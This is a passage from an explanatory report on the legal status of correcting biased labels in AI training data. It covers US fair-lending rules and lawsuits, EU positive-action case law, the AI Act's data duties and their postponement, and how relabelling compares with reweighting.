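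The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360 (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage lenders can still face them, and some state laws allow them for other loans.

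The rule also restricts a lawful way for lenders to consider group membership. ECOA allows special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups that might otherwise not get it. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* concludes that the rule practically eliminates these programs at for-profit lenders.

A more basic problem is that lenders often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally prohibits them from asking applicants about race or sex. To correct its data, a lender would have to estimate these from names and addresses, and some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may use such estimates even to check their own compliance.

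### Indirect discrimination and positive action in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer can try to justify indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination by race or sex is lawful only under narrow exceptions.

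One exception is *positive action*, which compensates for a group's disadvantages. The Court of Justice has limited it in a series of cases about jobs:

| Case | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to an individual man tipped the balance | Lawful, if the employer assesses every candidate objectively |
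| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Preference for a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one | Unlawful |

None of these cases involved training data, but they suggest where the limits might lie. A correction that gives women the labels an unbiased panel would have given them arguably grants them no priority, so it may not need the exception. Closing a gap that partly reflects qualifications is riskier. In the earlier file of 100 people, massaging promoted at least four women with bachelor's degrees, although the employer had accepted no man at that level. If a model learned from those labels to prefer less-qualified women, an employer would find that preference hard to defend after *Abrahamsson*.

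### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, university admissions and access to public benefits. Under the current text of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, developers must examine their datasets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also have suitable practices for labelling and for formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors in view of the system's purpose.

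Whether a biased label is an error depends on what it is meant to measure. If a manager rejected a woman, the label "rejected" correctly records the decision but may be wrong as a measure of whether she deserved the job. A developer who has to write down what the label is meant to measure can't easily avoid this question. In the American health-care case, the developer would have had to state that cost was being used to measure illness, and someone might have objected. But Article 10 doesn't prescribe any method of correction, and Ceccon and colleagues say that what developers must do in practice is "left completely undefined".

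These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and moved the rule on sensitive data to a new article.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 10 duties for uses such as hiring, credit and admissions | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
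| Article 10(5), the original permission to use sensitive data against bias | Deleted |
| Article 4a, the wider permission that replaced it | In force |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm could therefore start using a hiring model with uncorrected labels in 2027 and remain exempt from Article 10 for years, though anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

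EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. A developer who corrects labels by ethnicity therefore needs an exception, and Article 4a provides one where using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a developer who corrects labels by sex needs to follow only the ordinary data protection rules.

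The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, record why using it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The old permission covered only developers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers other developers and organisations that use AI systems, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised that such processing should still have to be strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported.

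The requirement to delete the data suits corrections made during training, because a developer can use ethnicity to calculate weights, train the model and then delete the column. Separate cut-offs would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system was in use, which is harder to fit within a rule that requires deletion once the correction is finished. In either case, Article 4a only permits the use of the data and doesn't protect the resulting model from a discrimination claim.

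### Is relabelling falsification?

Jiang and Nachum give a legal reason for preferring weights to new labels. They write, citing Barocas and Selbst, that changing labels or features may be prohibited because it can be seen as training on falsified data. This is an academic argument, and neither Title VII nor the EU's equality directives distinguish between changing a label and changing a weight.

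Changing labels and changing weights can have exactly the same effect. In the earlier hiring example, managers accepted 200 of the 500 experienced women, but an unbiased panel would have accepted 400. A developer could correct these women's data by either method.

| Training data for experienced women | Total weight of acceptances | Total weight of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 200 | 300 |
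| Change 200 rejections to acceptances | 400 | 100 |
| Give each acceptance a weight of 2 and each rejection a weight of 1/3 | 400 | 100 |

If the features don't distinguish these women from one another, every possible classifier makes the same weighted errors on the last two versions of the data. An algorithm that minimises those errors can't tell the versions apart. More generally, suppose p people with the same features and sex have positive labels and n have negative ones. Changing k of the negative labels is equivalent to using these weights:

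weight of each positive label = (p + k) / p

weight of each negative label = (n − k) / n

This works as long as at least one label is positive. The weights may have to vary with experience as well as sex, and Jiang and Nachum's weights for demographic parity don't vary with experience. But the decisions can match even with simpler weights, such as Blum and Stangl's single weight of 3 for accepted women.

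A man rejected by the resulting classifier would have been rejected under either method, and the developer would have used sex for the same purpose in both, so it is hard to see why his discrimination claim should depend on the method. Weighting is also not necessarily more accurate than relabelling. If the panel would have accepted 400 of these women, the relabelled file is closer to the fair labels than the original. If the managers were right, counting 300 correct rejections as 100 is as misleading as changing 200 of them to acceptances.

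The distinction matters more for individuals' records. The developer in the example can't tell which 200 of the 300 rejected women deserved an offer, so relabelling puts "accepted" beside the names of some women whom the panel would also have rejected. This is harmless in a training file that everyone knows has been altered, but it would mislead anyone who later used the file to count the women the firm had hired. EU data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose it serves.

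Overwriting the original labels could itself be unlawful, because American employers generally have to keep hiring records for at least a year, and lenders have to keep most consumer credit applications for 25 months. Developers can avoid this problem by relabeling a copy. Training on the altered labels is not deceptive, but presenting them to a client or regulator as the firm's real decisions would be, so the copy needs a clear description.

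### What records would show

A developer who expects a legal challenge should keep dated copies of the original labels, the corrected labels or weights, the code that produced them, and the assumption about bias with the evidence for it. The dates would show whether the correction came before anyone applied, which matters under *Ricci*. The assumption would show whether the developer was correcting an estimated error or aiming for equal numbers. With the original data, an expert could train the model without the correction and identify the applicants whose results changed.

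Such records can help either side, but they can't make an unlawful correction lawful. They would prove that the developer used group membership, and if the only reason given was to close the gap, they would support the claim of a man who lost out.

In the EU, keeping records can also conflict with the duty to delete sensitive data. Deleting the ethnicity column may not be enough, because the corrections can reveal what it contained. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing usually gives each combination of group and label a different weight, so anyone who sees a person's label and weight can work out their group. With massaging, a label changed from "rejected" to "accepted" shows that the person belongs to the disadvantaged group. A developer who uses reweighing can keep the formula and the number of people in each combination, and use them to check the weights without storing anyone's ethnicity.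 Massaging is harder to document without sensitive data, because checking it requires knowing whose labels changed.
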